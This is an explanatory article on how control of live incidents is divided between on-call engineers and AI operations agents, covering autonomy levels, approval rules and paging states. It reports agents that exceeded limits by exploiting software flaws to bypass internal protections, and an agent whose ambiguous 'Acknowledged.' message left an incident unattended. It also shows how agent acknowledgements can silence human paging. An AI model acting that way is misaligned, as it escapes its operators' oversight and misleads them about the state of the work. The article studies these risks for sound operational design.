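# Who Owns a Live Incident: Assigning and Transferring Control Between People and AI Agents

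## What it means to own an incident

An incident is an unplanned disruption of a live computer service, or the threat of one, that needs an immediate response. For example, a payment page might start returning errors, or a data centre might stop responding. Central IT departments used to handle incidents. Many companies have since moved the job to the teams that wrote the software, according to Atlassian's *IT incident management*. Those teams know the code best, and they may write it more carefully if its failures can wake them at night.

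AI agents now respond to incidents too. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads data, calls tools and may change the live service over many steps. Microsoft runs more than 1,300 such agents across its own services and says they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents. An incident can therefore belong to a person, an agent or both, and "belong" covers several things that do not always go together.

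### From alert to review

Monitoring software raises an alert when a measurement, such as the share of requests that fail, crosses a set limit. If the alert is urgent, a paging system sends a page (a push notification, text or phone call) to the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to receive alerts and respond. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users touch directly and 30 minutes for less pressing ones. The shorter time is needed because a service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, and one slow response can use up all of that.

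The engineer then acknowledges the alert, which records that they have accepted it and, in most paging systems, stops further calls to other people. If no one acknowledges it, the system escalates by calling in someone else. People also escalate when they cannot resolve the problem themselves. Atlassian's *What is an escalation policy?* separates escalation by seniority from escalation by expertise, such as when a back-end developer finds that the fault lies in another team's product. *Being On-Call*, by the paging software company PagerDuty, recommends that an unanswered page move to a backup engineer after five minutes and then to the entire team, a step PagerDuty's own operations team has reached once.

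Investigation and mitigation come next. A mitigation is an action that reduces the harm to users, such as undoing a release, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Google's *Incident Response* recommends assessing the impact, mitigating it, and then finding the root cause. One of the chapter's cases shows how harm can last longer when responders don't mitigate first. Customers in Europe could not create new clusters (groups of machines that run their software) on a Google service for 6 hours and 40 minutes. Responders traced the problem to a corrupted software image just before 10 a.m., then spent more than two hours on precise repairs. Google's reviewers concluded that rolling every image back to a known good state would have ended the harm by about 10 a.m.

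After the harm stops, the incident still has to be resolved, which means that the service is back in its earlier condition and somebody has reason to think it will stay there. In 2017 a bug in Google's home speakers made them fetch certain files 50 times too often. Responders stopped the effects three times without having found the bug, and in between the faulty release kept spreading until users were losing half their requests over a weekend. Google's teams also write a review, or postmortem, with a full timeline after a significant incident. Google found that an incident takes about six hours on average, including that follow-up work, so it wants no more than two in a twelve-hour shift.

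### Why command is separate from repair

A small incident needs only one on-call engineer. Larger ones also have an incident commander, who directs the response, assigns tasks and decides priorities, without necessarily making repairs. The idea comes from the Incident Command System, which firefighters devised in 1968 for wildfires. Google's *Managing Incidents* recommends starting a formal response if a second team needs to help, customers can see the outage, or the problem is still unsolved after an hour of concentrated work.

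The same chapter explains the role through a fictional engineer, Mary, whose data centres are failing one after another. While she searches the logs, executives keep calling for estimates. A colleague she has woken calls in another, Malcolm, without telling her, and Malcolm makes his own change to the live service. The servers restart and then crash. Everyone was doing their job as they saw it. In the second version, Mary asks a colleague, Sabrina, to take command as soon as the second data centre fails, while Mary continues the repair. Sabrina writes the updates, finds more people and tells each newcomer to put Mary's tasks first and keep her informed. Under Google's rule, only the operations team, meaning the people assigned to the repair, may modify the system during an incident.

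Besides Malcolm's change, the other reason for the separation is attention. Great Circle's *Why is it important to separate the Incident Commander and Tech Lead* (2018), by a practitioner who worked on incidents at Google, contrasts the repairer, who has to concentrate on the keyboard, with the commander, who has to keep looking around. Someone who tries to do both gets stuck in one role for many minutes while the other goes undone. PagerDuty's *Different Roles* has the commander delegate every repair action. The role does not depend on rank. Under PagerDuty's *Incident Commander* rules, an intern with the right knowledge can be the commander, and the commander outranks everyone else on the call, whatever their day job.

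Sources disagree about who should take command first. At Google, the person who declares the incident typically takes command, and this is often the engineer who got the page. Great Circle prefers to keep that engineer on the repair, since they have already opened the dashboards and tested a few theories, and to bring in someone new to command. Google's failed-clusters case lends this some support. The on-call engineer became commander by default, and several responders investigated separately without coordinating. There was no formal structure until two hours after the first page, when a more experienced colleague took command and put her in charge of the repair. But when lightning struck a data centre's power supply in another Google case, the on-call engineer kept command throughout and the response went well. Other people made the repairs that time, and separating command from repair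 may matter more than who commands.

Google also has a rule that the commander holds every role they have not delegated, so every role always has a holder.

### The four parts of ownership

Ownership is the current duty to see an incident through. When one engineer handles a small failure alone, that duty comes with everything needed to carry it out, and nobody has reason to separate them. Together, the duty and what it requires have four parts.

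The duty to respond comes from the on-call rota. PagerDuty expects its on-call engineers to answer at 2 a.m., and an engineer who gets a page is responsible for resolving the problem even if the work will outlast the shift. The engineer can hand it to the next person on call only if that person agrees. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* assigns each shift to a single engineer, partly to avoid the bystander effect, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others.

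Command is the power to direct the response and settle disagreements in it. An engineer working alone has it automatically. Once Sabrina takes command, Mary must still work on the failure, but she no longer decides who else joins or what the company tells its customers.

Authority to act is the technical and organisational permission to change the live service. PagerDuty tells its engineers that they are "empowered to dive into any problem and act to fix it". GitLab's *Incident Roles* is more specific, saying that a responder may always switch a recently changed feature flag (a setting that turns part of the software on or off) back to its earlier state without asking anyone. Microsoft splits this authority in two for Azure SRE Agent, the operations agent it sells. Permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource, and a "run mode" determines whether it must ask before changing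 one. To act alone, the agent needs both the permissions and a run mode that lets it make changes without asking. Only the agent's administrators can approve its proposals, so an on-call engineer without that role could have the duty to respond but be unable to approve them.

Accountability is the duty to answer afterwards for what one did or did not do. Google's postmortems avoid blaming individuals, but someone still has to write them, explain the decisions and make sure the fixes are made.

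*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes a similar point about handing work to AI agents in general. It argues that delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a task, which affects who is accountable for the outcome. A company that "gives incidents to the agent" without saying which of the four parts it means has left most of the arrangement undecided.

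### What an operations agent can hold

An operations agent is an AI agent connected to a company's monitoring, records and deployment tools so that it can work on incidents. Companies have long had scripts that restart a server when its memory fills up. Microsoft points out that a script runs the same action whatever the context, whereas an agent first gathers evidence and uses it to choose an action. The same symptom may therefore lead an agent to restart a server one night and add capacity the next. An agent can also continue after a failed attempt. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google's agent, AI Operator, applies a mitigation, waits to see whether the alert clears and, if it does not, investigates again and forms a new plan. This flexibility makes it sensible to discuss whether an agent, unlike a script, can own an incident.

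Products on sale or in use today differ widely in how much of the four parts they hold. PagerDuty's agent, Paige, holds almost none. According to PagerDuty's *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy*, a customer can put it on call as a "virtual responder", but it works in parallel with the human responders and doesn't replace any step in the chain of calls, so the engineer still gets the page. Paige collects evidence and may recommend a workflow.

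In Microsoft's worked example, the agent takes on the duty to respond without any authority to act. At 3:47 a.m. an alert reports high memory use on a live service. The agent acknowledges it, and the paging system now shows "Acknowledged by SRE Agent". The agent finds that memory has climbed to 94% over two hours and that there has been no recent release. It retrieves a past incident in which a restart helped, proposes a restart, and waits for a person to press a button to approve it. If that person is asleep, the agent cannot repair the service, and the person who could approve the repair does not know it is needed.

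AI Operator's authority depends on the stakes. It mitigates minor incidents by itself but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. It calls a person when it finds no cause or when the situation falls outside its operating limits. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a looser arrangement at Reducto, a customer of the AI company Cognition. There the agent handles most engineering alerts first, and often fixes medium-severity problems itself or prepares and tests a code change before paging an engineer. An agent that decides when a person hears about a problem has some command of the incident, even if no one meant to grant it.

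AI agents take full command of incidents less often than headlines suggest. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, credits agents with helping smaller teams find root causes and patch faster, which is investigation and repair rather than command. An agent could still command an incident without any authority to act on systems itself, by assigning tasks to people who make the changes. Tomašev and colleagues note that ride-hailing and logistics firms already let algorithms assign and order people's work, with poor results for the workers' welfare.

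Agents are also better at some parts of handling an incident than others. Devin Oncall succeeded on every test in SREGym, a benchmark in which an agent must identify the cause of a fault in a live system and mitigate it in the same run. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), published a month before that product's launch, tested agents under harder conditions, with noisy alerts and overlapping faults over sustained operation. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located the fault but, as the load grew, rarely repaired it in time. On that evidence, it may make sense to trust an agent with the investigation well before the repair.

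People remain accountable in all of these arrangements. In a simulated outage that Google Cloud engineers describe, the agent proposes a change, an engineer named Ramón authorises it, and the tool logs both steps. Even when the log shows that an agent made a change, a person has to answer to the customer for it.

### Human-owned, agent-owned and shared

An incident is human-owned, agent-owned or shared, depending on who holds command and the authority to act. It is human-owned when a person holds both. An agent may still investigate and propose changes, and it may carry out each change once a person has approved it. It is agent-owned when the agent holds both, within limits that people set beforehand, and so chooses and takes the next step without asking. It is shared when command and authority are divided between them. Usually a person directs the response and the agent may make certain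 changes without asking.

By this test, Microsoft's 3:47 a.m. incident is human-owned, even though the paging system displays the agent's name. The label applies to an incident, not a product, because AI Operator can own a minor failure at noon and only advise on a serious one an hour later.

Suppose an online shop's checkout service starts failing at 02:00 after a configuration change. Customers can fill a basket but cannot pay. The first on-call engineer is asleep, and a second will be called if the first does not answer. An agent can see the errors begin in the monitoring tools and could undo the change through the deployment tools.

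| | Human-owned | Shared | Agent-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | The first engineer, then the second if the first does not answer | The engineer on call for the incident as a whole; the agent for its allotted steps | The agent; an engineer must answer if it calls |
| Command | The engineer who acknowledges | The engineer who acknowledges | The agent, within its limits |
| Authority to act | The engineer; the agent can only propose undoing the change | The agent for undoing the change; the engineer for any repair | The agent for every action on its approved list; engineers can stop it |
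| Accountability | The engineer for the response; the checkout team for the rota | The engineer for directing the response; the checkout team for what it lets the agent do | The checkout team, which gave the agent its authority |

In the human-owned version, nobody changes the checkout until a page wakes someone, even if the agent finds the faulty setting quickly. In the agent-owned version, the agent can undo the configuration change within minutes and both engineers may sleep until morning, which is a good outcome if that change caused the incident. In the shared version, the agent can change the live service from the start, but nobody is in command until an engineer acknowledges the page.

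## Choosing human, agent or shared ownership

The checkout team would do better to divide the response into steps and decide who may act at each step, for each kind of incident, than to use one of these three arrangements every time. An agent may be excellent at finding the faulty setting but poor at judging whether to undo it, and the team may let it restart a server but not touch the database.

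A team can assign ownership with a grid. The rows are the kinds of incident the service has had, taken from past reviews, plus one row for any kind the team has never seen. The columns are the steps: noticing the problem, investigating it, choosing a mitigation, approving it, carrying it out and checking that it worked. In each cell the team writes "person", "agent" or "agent after approval". Then it changes the agent's permissions to match, because an agent with full access to a database can delete it no matter what the team wrote in the grid.

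In *Shift-AI*, Aires describes a simpler version from Mercedes-Benz.io, the carmaker's software company. It has three phases: finding the cause, mitigation and resolution. The agent helps within each phase, and a person decides whether its work is good enough to move to the next. The rule is easy to explain and enforce, but repairs can't start until someone is awake to approve the diagnosis. Aires's team has not yet gone beyond the first phase, so its agents only investigate.

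### Google's autonomy levels

An autonomy level is a grade stating which steps of the response an agent may take without human approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out the five levels that Google uses:

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Mitigate | Actuate | Self Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, Manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, Assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
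| L2, Partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, High | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, Full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The heading "Mitigate" is confusing because the text accompanying the table calls this step approval, meaning the decision to let a proposed change go ahead. "Actuate" means making the change. So at L2 the agent investigates and proposes a change, but makes it only after a person approves. "Self Direct" means managing the whole series of steps until the service is healthy again, including trying something else if the first mitigation fails.

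Google treats L2 both as a trial period, in which engineers learn whether they can trust the safety checks, and as a fallback when one of those checks fails. At L3 the agent acts alone, but only in well-defined situations. People often get a notification, and they still handle new problems that take several steps to solve. At L4 the agent handles those problems too.

Incidents at L0, L1 and L2 are human-owned because a person decides on every change. At L3, ownership is shared if an engineer directs the response while the agent makes its permitted changes, but the agent owns the incident if it fixes the problem and the engineer only reads about it afterward. At L4, the agent owns the incident from start to finish.

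AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents, so a single agent can have more than one level. The boundary is unclear in some cases because "critical" describes the operation and "minor" describes the incident. Switching off one unimportant feature during a major outage, for example, fits neither. AI Operator can also make a new plan after a failed mitigation, which is a mark of L4 under Google's definitions. A team that borrows these levels should list the actions and incidents that each one covers.

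The level numbers also mean different things at different companies. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, adapts a scale from self-driving cars. At level 3, people and AI respond together, and people leave the response only at level 4, whereas Google's L3 already lets the agent act without approval. Palcuie's scale has a useful extra column for where the automation works, since an agent may do well on one carefully monitored service and badly when another team adopts it.

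The order of the levels is also disputed. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), podcast host Darin Pope describes a ladder that places restarting or rolling back a service in response to a known pattern before investigating the cause. Google puts investigation first. Pope's order fits ordinary scripts, which need no diagnosis. A team could reasonably let an agent make a few familiar repairs before trusting its explanations of unfamiliar failures.

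### What should decide who acts

The choice of owner depends mainly on two properties of the action, its reversibility and its reach (how many users it can affect), and three properties of the incident, its severity, its novelty and the harm delay would cause.

**Reversibility.** If someone can undo an action quickly, a mistake does little harm beyond the lost time. Aires would require explicit approval for irreversible or high-impact actions and only supervision for small, reversible ones, however polished the agent looks in a demonstration. Palcuie similarly advises trying an easy rollback to see whether the errors fall, even before the cause is certain.

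Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect rollbacks to become riskier as AI writes more code. If dozens of changes have gone out since the last version that worked, returning to that version may also remove bug fixes and security patches. They prefer to switch off only the faulty part with a feature flag. The grid should therefore have separate entries for "undo the last release" and "switch off one flag", even though both count as undoing something.

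**Reach.** An agent's mistake can spread faster and further than a person's, so it matters how much of the service one action can affect. Google requires every tool an agent uses to offer a dry run, which predicts the effect of an action without carrying it out. It also builds limits into the tools so that no single request from an agent or an engineer can take down the live service.

An action's reach can change from hour to hour. Google's example is draining a cell, which means sending no more traffic to a group of machines. This is normally low-risk, but when regional traffic peaks, the remaining machines may not be able to handle the extra load. Google assesses each action when the agent proposes it, based on the time of day, releases in progress, other incidents and how much of its permitted failure the service has already used. It can also lower the agent's level immediately.

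A more severe incident does more harm per minute, which favours letting the agent act at once, but a wrong action may also do more damage. Google prefers human approval for critical operations. One practical reason to agree is that a serious incident usually has several people on the call already, so approval takes seconds. For a minor incident, waking an engineer may be more disruptive than the incident itself.

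**Novelty.** Agents draw on old incidents, written procedures and whatever data their owners have connected. Google keeps L3 for familiar situations for this reason. But an agent may not notice that a situation is unfamiliar. Aires describes an agent that wrote a plausible report about the wrong service. The fault was in another service that the first had recently started to depend on, but nobody had told the agent about the new dependency. A team shouldn't rely only on the agent to decide whether an incident is new. It can also check simple facts, such as whether the alert has fired before and whether anyone has recently changed how the services connect.

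**Effect of delay.** An agent that needs approval must wait until someone who can give it is found. If a service is allowed only a few minutes of downtime a quarter, many such waits would exceed that limit. A slow report that finishes an hour late may not matter to anyone until morning. A human can approve the repair then, and letting even a very good agent act alone would gain little.

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, is trying to make approval less necessary. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a preview of Greenlight, a service in which customers write rules for their agents. AWS claims it can prove mathematically that an agent will never break them. Greenlight is not specifically for incidents, but such proof would help with reach and reversibility, since a team could, for example, rule out deleting a database. It would help much less in choosing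 a repair, because the rules may allow an agent to undo the wrong setting as well as the right one.

### Four actions in the checkout incident

When the checkout fails at 02:00, the agent might want to do any of four things:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Whom could a mistake affect? | Who should be able to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | There is nothing to undo | Almost nobody | The agent, in every incident |
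| Undo the configuration change | Yes, by applying the change again | Customers at the checkout, who already cannot pay | The agent, if the errors began just after this change; otherwise a person approves |
| Shift traffic to another data centre | Usually, within minutes | Everyone whom the second data centre serves | The agent, if a dry run shows enough spare capacity; a person approves at busy times |
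| Delete and rebuild the database | Perhaps not | Every customer with an order | An engineer; the agent may only prepare the steps |

Letting an agent read the logs is an easy decision, but the team should still block its access to customers' private data and prevent it from running searches large enough to slow the service.

The agent's speed helps most in undoing the configuration change. Suppose the shop normally takes ten orders a minute at that hour, and an engineer needs ten minutes to wake up, log in and approve the repair. Waiting for the engineer loses about 100 orders. If the agent identifies the right cause seven times in ten, acting at once saves 70 orders on average. The other three times, it must restore a setting that was not to blame, which is a nuisance, but customers already couldn't pay.

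Letting the agent undo a setting change is riskier when the checkout is only partly broken. If one customer in fifty is seeing errors, a wrong change could stop the other forty-nine from paying too. It is also riskier if the setting fixed a security problem the day before, because undoing it could bring the problem back. The team should therefore let the agent undo changes to particular kinds of setting, not all configuration changes.

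Shifting traffic probably wouldn't help in this incident, though it looks harmless in comparison and may be the best first move for a fault in one data centre. If the faulty configuration has reached both data centres, customers will see the same errors from the second one. The move could also overload machines that were still showing products and filling baskets correctly. A dry run can warn about the load, but a person or an agent still has to judge whether the move makes sense.

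Deleting the database should stay with a person even if the agent is nearly always right. Losing the records of all earlier orders would outweigh any number of orders rescued at 02:00. A complete, recent backup would make the deletion recoverable, but someone has to test the backup first. There is also no evidence here that the database is at fault, so the agent would propose deleting it only after a bad diagnosis, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

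With these entries, ownership of the checkout incident depends on when an engineer is paged. Ownership is shared if the alert also pages an engineer to direct the response. The agent owns the incident if it pages an engineer only when its repair fails.

### Isolating a computer during an attack

Security incidents make the choice harder because the attacker is trying to keep access. Suppose monitoring software finds a company computer sending data to a known attacker address. The agent could cut the computer off from the rest of the network.

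Every minute of delay may let the attacker reach another machine, which is a strong reason to let the agent act alone. But *STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that actions such as isolating a machine, stopping a program or restarting a service can interrupt legitimate work or destroy evidence. Isolation is less reversible than it looks, because reconnecting the machine later does not bring back the interrupted work or the lost evidence.

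The answer probably depends on the computer. If it is one employee's laptop, the agent can isolate it immediately and tell a security engineer, because a mistake would probably do no more than annoy the employee. If it is the server that handles all the shop's payments, a person should approve isolating it, unless the team has already decided that stolen payment data would be worse than an outage. In either case, wiping the machine should be a separate entry in the grid that needs its own approval.

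The agent shouldn't close the incident by itself either. A working service is a fairly good sign that an ordinary failure is over, but after an attack, stolen passwords may still work and the attacker may have left a hidden way back in.

Some evidence suggests that agents can do this work. Jiang and colleagues built STAIR, an agent system that keeps a running map of the affected machines, the attacker's activity and the responses so far, and a benchmark of 44 simulated attacks. On the cases held back for testing, STAIR had an overall defence score of 0.95, about 10% better than the next best system. In a second simulation, with attacks continuing alongside ordinary activity, it reduced the penalties for poor defence by about 29% compared with the best alternative. Those are good results, but they come from simulations, and an agent that disconnects a real company's payment server can lose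 the company sales.

### How well agents perform so far

Most measurements from real operations concern investigation, where a person still decides what to do. The best-designed comparison comes from Google, where Papapanagiotou and colleagues ran an A/B test, which gives a feature to one group and withholds it from another. They tested an AI system that offers engineers a likely cause and suggests how to check it. The average time to mitigate an incident fell by 10%. This is an L1 system, so the gain came from information alone. The paper does not report the number of incidents or a margin of error.

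Google reports a much larger figure, a cut of roughly 44% in the time to mitigate, for its investigation dashboards, which gather the evidence about an incident on one page. This figure is harder to interpret because it applies only to "supported incidents", and the paper does not explain what Google compared them with. Those incidents may be more familiar, and so easier to fix even without the dashboards. The dashboards' machine-learning system also increased the number of anomalies found by 195%, but the additional findings are not necessarily correct.

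A team at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses an agent for triage, which means finding out whether an alarm is real, what has broken and who is affected. Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. Its accounts on the company's cloud systems are also read-only. When an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent took 13 minutes and 35 seconds to post a diagnosis, which narrowed the cause to either a software bug or a problem with adding capacity. An engineer then decided what to do.

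The 96.9% figure suggests that a team can delegate nearly all triage activity without letting the agent change anything. It doesn't measure how often the agent is right. The other 3.1% of activity could also carry much more than 3.1% of the risk, since a single bad change can do more harm than thousands of searches.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement for the internal system that tests and releases its code. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude posts its first analysis in a median of 14 minutes, and in the fastest cases it names the cause within four. People usually make the repair. In one late-night case, Claude linked 44 missing tests to a feature flag that someone had turned on that morning, and said the flag was safe to turn off. An engineer asked a colleague to turn it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the repair had worked. A separate agent can turn flags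 up or down during new releases, using an engineer's own permissions.

This is a promising example of giving an agent different authority for different jobs. However, Anthropic is promoting a product, and the article does not compare these times with those of engineers working alone. Fourteen minutes would be slow for the checkout, where an engineer should already be working on the incident by then.

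Recommending the next action is harder than collecting evidence. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ActionNex, a Microsoft system that follows large outages through data, chat messages and meeting transcripts and recommends what each responder should do next. They used eight real outages on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, five to build the system's memory and three to evaluate it. In one example, at 04:22, ActionNex recommended a controlled restart of machines that had shut down after overheating, and the engineers had begun one by 04:37.

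The system's precision was 71.4%, the share of its recommendations that matched something the human responders did. Its recall, the share of the responders' actions that it recommended, was 52.8%, or 54.8% when the researchers counted only actions that Microsoft's written procedures supported. It missed more of the responders' actions at the beginning of an outage, when there was less evidence.

These figures could understate or overstate how good the system is. The researchers judged most of the recommendations that didn't match what people did to be reasonable. But people make mistakes during outages, so matching their actions is not the same as being right. GPT-5.2, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, did the reasoning, and a version of the same model judged the matches. Lin and colleagues have not yet measured whether ActionNex shortens outages. ActionNex also does not carry out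 its own recommendations, so 71.4% is not a success rate for an agent acting alone.

Companies that sell these systems report bigger gains. Salesforce's own figure is a 70–80% cut in the time to resolve common incidents. Impressions of time saved also call for caution. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), the incident specialist John Allspaw recalls a 2025 study in which software developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but a team can still misjudge its own speed.

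None of these studies compares an agent that acts alone with the same agent waiting for approval. Teams choosing between L2 and L3 need that comparison most, and without it they have to rely partly on argument for now.

### Should an agent answer first?

Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, thinks agents can already do most on-call work. Hochstein (2026) reports in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that Tane wants an agent to receive every alert, investigate, fix what it can, and page a person only for something new, with the evidence ready. Tane does not expect most teams to do this, but thinks they should.

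There is a good case for letting agents handle obvious rollbacks, even if one discounts Tane's commercial interest. Palcuie, who is much more sceptical about what agents can do now, calls on-call work a tax on people for systems that cannot look after themselves. An engineer may be paged at 3:00 and 4:30 a.m. and still have to attend a 9:00 meeting. If agents handled these rollbacks, engineers could spend more time preventing whole classes of failure.

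Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, agrees that agents will fix many incidents but worries about the complex ones they can't fix. Tane expects the agent to call a person in those cases. Hochstein thinks it may instead try a repair, make things worse and try again. The people who eventually join would have to understand the original failure and everything the agent had done, possibly while the agent was still making changes.

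Hochstein thinks better models may not remove this problem, because more capable agents may also be harder to predict. Hochstein's example is a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal protections. An engineer who did that to finish a job would seem unreasonable to colleagues. People don't yet have as good an idea of how agents will behave under pressure as they do of how their colleagues will.

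Much of this disagreement is about whether an agent can recognize when it can't handle a problem. Palcuie's experience gives some reason to doubt that it can. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to process the same text again. When the cache breaks, they must redo a great deal of work, and the number of requests on the graph roughly doubles just as the errors appear. Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note can prevent that mistake, but it can't prevent Claude from confusing correlation with cause in a different incident.

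An agent in this position would not page anyone, because it would treat its wrong answer as correct. Google's rule that AI Operator must call a person when it finds no cause would not catch the mistake either. This seems to me the most serious problem with Tane's proposal.

It is also a reason to limit what the agent may do without approval, since a wrong diagnosis does far less harm when the agent can make only reversible repairs.

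The same talk includes a case in which Claude did better than its user would have. On New Year's Eve, Anthropic's service began returning errors. Claude traced them to requests that each contained exactly 22 images, sent by about 200 accounts. Those accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 that someone had created in the same period, most of them still unused. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie would have recorded a software bug and would not have called the account abuse team, to which the incident belonged.

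Palcuie concludes that models are superhuman at gathering evidence but can't yet be trusted to run the response, and worries that engineers will lose skills they no longer practise. The talk dates from early 2026, and some opinions have changed since. On DevOps Paradox in November, Nawaz Dhandala, the head of the monitoring company OneUptime, said he was ready to give an agent the pager, which he would not have done six months earlier. Dhandala has a product to sell, but the proposal is more cautious than it sounds, because the agent investigates and writes a fix while the engineer sleeps, then pages the engineer to review it. In Google's terms, that is closer to L2 than to L3.

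Beth Adele Long, who works with Allspaw at the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, would give agents only read access during incidents. She considered an exception for trivial cases, but told Salter that any access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous. Incidents are already confusing, and having to reverse a strange decision that an agent made at high speed would add to the confusion.

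That seems right for broad access to a live service. It is less convincing for the checkout, where letting the agent undo one kind of setting would be very useful and fairly safe. Read-only access also makes customers wait for someone to wake up, and it doesn't remove all the danger, because an engineer who believes an agent's wrong diagnosis can still make the wrong change. Long notes that bad predictions from AI harm responders' performance more than good ones improve it.

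Long does see a role for AI in supporting the incident commander, for instance by working out which expert to call or who has worked so long that they need a break. Stevens reports that Incident Command, a product introduced in December 2026 by the operations-agent company NeuBird, instead makes the agent the commander and brings in people when it needs their judgment. NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, says it can cut the time to roll out a security patch from a week to seconds. This vendor claim comes from an interview at a trade event for which the outlet's video arm was a paid media partner.

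NeuBird also promises human approval for every action its agents take. If that promise covers Incident Command, the agent would direct the response while people kept the authority to act, the reverse of the usual shared arrangement. Approving each repair would not by itself let an engineer change the agent's priorities or call in a different team. Before the first incident, a customer would need to decide who can overrule the agent on those decisions.

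## Recording the owner when the alert fires

The checkout team's grid sets out who should act. The paging system keeps a separate record of who owns the incident and pages people based on it. An agent that can change this record can stop the system from paging people, even if the team never meant to give the agent that power.

### Three states and a list of people

PagerDuty's *Incidents* describes three states for an incident. It starts as triggered, while the system looks for someone to take it. It becomes acknowledged when a user "claims ownership of the issue", and resolved when someone marks it as fixed or the alerts behind it clear. Datadog's *Pages*, the guide to a rival product, describes the same three states.

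While an incident is triggered, PagerDuty works down an escalation list. According to its *Escalation Policy Basics*, the first person is notified immediately, and the list has no setting to delay this. Each person has 30 minutes to respond by default, and the team can change this timer to any length from one minute up. Google typically gives engineers five minutes to respond for user-facing services. The list can repeat up to nine times, after which the incident stays with the last person and the notifications stop.

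A second timer, the acknowledgement timeout, is for people who acknowledge an incident and then forget it or fall asleep again. When it runs out, the incident returns to the triggered state and the calls resume. But PagerDuty's *Configurable Service Settings* lists this timer as off by default, so an acknowledged incident can stay silent indefinitely. PagerDuty also sends no message by default when someone acknowledges an incident, so colleagues may not notice that the wrong person has taken it.

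These rules work fairly well for people, because when an engineer presses the button, everyone else can assume that someone is awake and knows about the incident. If an agent presses it, the system still shows an owner, but possibly no person knows about the incident.

### When the agent acknowledges

Azure SRE Agent acknowledges the alert itself, as it did at 3:47 a.m. in the earlier example. Microsoft's comparison of incidents before and after a customer adopts the agent lists "Sleep interrupted" as yes before and no after.

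With PagerDuty, that is only partly true. According to Microsoft, the agent checks for new incidents every minute and picks them up within one or two minutes. By then PagerDuty has already notified the first engineer, though that notification may be only a quiet buzz. PagerDuty advises engineers to set up several rounds of noisy notifications for urgent incidents, and an acknowledgement cancels the remaining rounds. If the agent acknowledges the incident, it can therefore cancel the call that would have woken the engineer.

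This does no harm if the agent then fixes the problem. But if the agent needs approval, the fix is delayed until someone finds its proposal. A customer can also configure the agent to repeat a failed investigation several times before it calls a person, so the agent keeps control of the incident for longer.

The default settings make this more worrying. When a customer connects PagerDuty, the option to create a "quickstart" response plan is already ticked. Microsoft says this plan lets the agent handle P1 incidents, the highest priority, with full autonomy. Elsewhere, Microsoft suggests that a team might send low-priority incidents to the agent and keep high-priority ones for people, which is closer to what Google does. A customer who accepts the defaults gets nearly the opposite. The quickstart plan also runs alongside any plans the customer writes, so the agent may process the same incident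 twice. Microsoft advises deleting the quickstart plan in that case.

An agent can mislead people without touching the paging system. The essay *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* gives an illustrative case in which an agent posts a summary of an alert in the team's chat channel 19 seconds after it fires, ending with "Acknowledged." The incident commander reads this on her phone and goes back to sleep. But the agent meant only that it had received the alert, and nobody works on the incident for 41 minutes. A team can avoid this particular mistake with a simple rule that forbids its agent to use words such as "acknowledged" or "on it" in chat.

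Ownership also needs care when an agent opens the incident itself. At Reducto, according to Rachleff and colleagues, Devin noticed a worrying trend across several alerts and opened an incident long before the company's main production alerts fired, which reduced the harm. In PagerDuty, however, an incident that a user declares and assigns to themselves starts out acknowledged, and PagerDuty pages no one. An agent that opens incidents there should assign them to the escalation list, never to its own account.

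### Agents that leave the page alone

PagerDuty's agent, Paige, starts work when the incident triggers and runs in parallel with the people on call, so neither has to wait for the other. Paige posts its findings beside the incident or in the team's Slack channel, where an engineer who has just woken up can read them. The feature is still in early access, so its behaviour may change.

PagerDuty's *Paige (SRE Agent)* lists five things the agent can do to look up and manage incidents, including finding details of incidents and services and adding a note to an incident. The list does not include acknowledging an incident, but the guide also describes Paige marking an incident as resolved during the final write-up. Resolving an incident stops the calls just as acknowledging it does, so a customer should check who has to confirm the resolution.

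Google's AI Alert intercepts an alert before it pages the engineer and has about two minutes to attach evidence, such as recent releases and similar past incidents. It can only read data. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the limit is tight because any delay in mitigation is harmful. A two-minute delay is reasonable if the engineer would otherwise spend ten minutes collecting the same evidence, but the checkout would lose about 20 orders whenever the evidence turned out to be useless.

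### An acknowledgement with no clear owner

Check Point, a security company, offers an automated workflow step that acknowledges a PagerDuty incident. According to Check Point's *Acknowledge Alert*, calls about the incident stop while it remains acknowledged, but the step does not assign the incident to a specific user. PagerDuty records the acknowledgement under whatever email address the customer entered when connecting the two products.

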